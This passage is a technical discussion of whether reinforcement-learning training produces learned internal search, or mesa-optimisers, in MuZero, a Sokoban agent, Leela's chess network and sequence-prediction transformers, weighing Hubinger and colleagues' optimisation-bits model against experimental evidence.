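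Training might also have produced a second search inside MuZero's networks, in addition to the one that programmers wrote. Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when training favours a network that searches. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Training has P bits to spend and has to prepare the network for N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. The network can apply x bits of its own whenever it acts, but teaching it to do so costs f(x). Training then favours the x that maximises

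$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

Suppose training can supply P = 10,000 units of optimisation, and uses f(x) = x² of them to teach the network to supply x units through its own search in each situation. The function is chosen only for illustration. The remaining units are divided evenly among the kinds of situation the network faces. With 10 kinds, the best x is 5, and the network's own search supplies 0.5% of the optimisation in each. With 100 kinds, the best x is 50 and the share is 40%. With 200 kinds, the share is 100%. The more varied the task, the more useful it is to teach the network to search instead of preparing it for every situation separately.

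Hubinger and colleagues also suggest that a hard-coded tree search reduces the benefit of a learned one, which would make a mesa-optimiser unlikely in MuZero. Their formula doesn't imply this, because the best x stays the same if the hard-coded search adds a fixed number of bits in every situation. Their suggestion follows only if extra optimisation is worth less once the hard-coded search has run. That seems reasonable for a game like *Hero*, but less so for Go, where MuZero kept improving with more search, up to 10 seconds per move.

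MuZero's training also favors learned search within the networks to some extent, since looking a few moves ahead would help them match their training targets. Hubinger and colleagues expect learned search to be more likely in recurrent networks, which can store intermediate results and continue from them. MuZero's representation function has no such memory, but Leela's network also lacks it and still looks several moves ahead.

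### More direct evidence from Sokoban and chess

The Sokoban results test the claim about ordinary training much more directly, because nobody gave the DRC a search routine, a separate model or search results to imitate. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* notes that DRC agents have outperformed MuZero in Sokoban, so a network can do well on a task that demands foresight without a hand-written search routine.

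However, the DRC may not search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. When it replaces a blocked path, it may compare plans by their scores, or it may work more like Demski's missile. The experiments changed the agent's plan but not the effects of its actions, so they don't show whether it would pass Kenton and colleagues' test either.

Leela's chess network is less direct evidence about learned planning than the Sokoban agent, because it learned from the results of a hand-written search. But the network had to develop its own way of connecting a future move to the present one, so it is better evidence than the complete MuZero agent.

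Chess also provides a partial test of a 2019 prediction. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a Q-learning network that could play chess well without a search routine would plausibly have to run something like a tree search internally. Ruoss and colleagues later trained a transformer that played very strongly against humans without a search routine, though it learned from Stockfish's evaluations and not by Q-learning. Nobody has shown that this transformer runs a tree search internally, and the look-ahead in Leela's network is more specialised than a tree search. Strong play may therefore require less internal search than Hubinger and colleagues expected.

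Other networks have developed parts of what a planner needs. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Freeman and colleagues in which agents trained by model-free methods on a simple car-racing game learned, as a by-product, to predict the outcomes of their actions. They also cite a 2023 study in which von Oswald and colleagues reverse-engineered transformers trained to predict sequences and found internal objectives and a simple algorithm for optimising them. These transformers come closer to meeting Hubinger and colleagues' definition than the Sokoban agent does, but they predict sequences and don't choose actions in an environment.

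*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* compares the Sokoban agent's revised plans with the way DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained largely by reinforcement learning, corrects itself partway through a problem. The comparison is suggestive, but evidence about one system doesn't establish the mechanism of the other, because DeepSeek-R1 writes its corrections out as text and the Sokoban agent's plans are in its activations. In Luo and colleagues' 2026 experiments with language models, probes could often identify the best action when the models chose a different one, which is another reason for caution.

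To show that the Sokoban agent is a mesa-optimiser, researchers would need to find activations that score its candidate plans. They could then raise the score of a worse plan while leaving the plans themselves unchanged. If the agent switched to the worse plan, this would be strong evidence that training had produced both a search and the objective that guides it.
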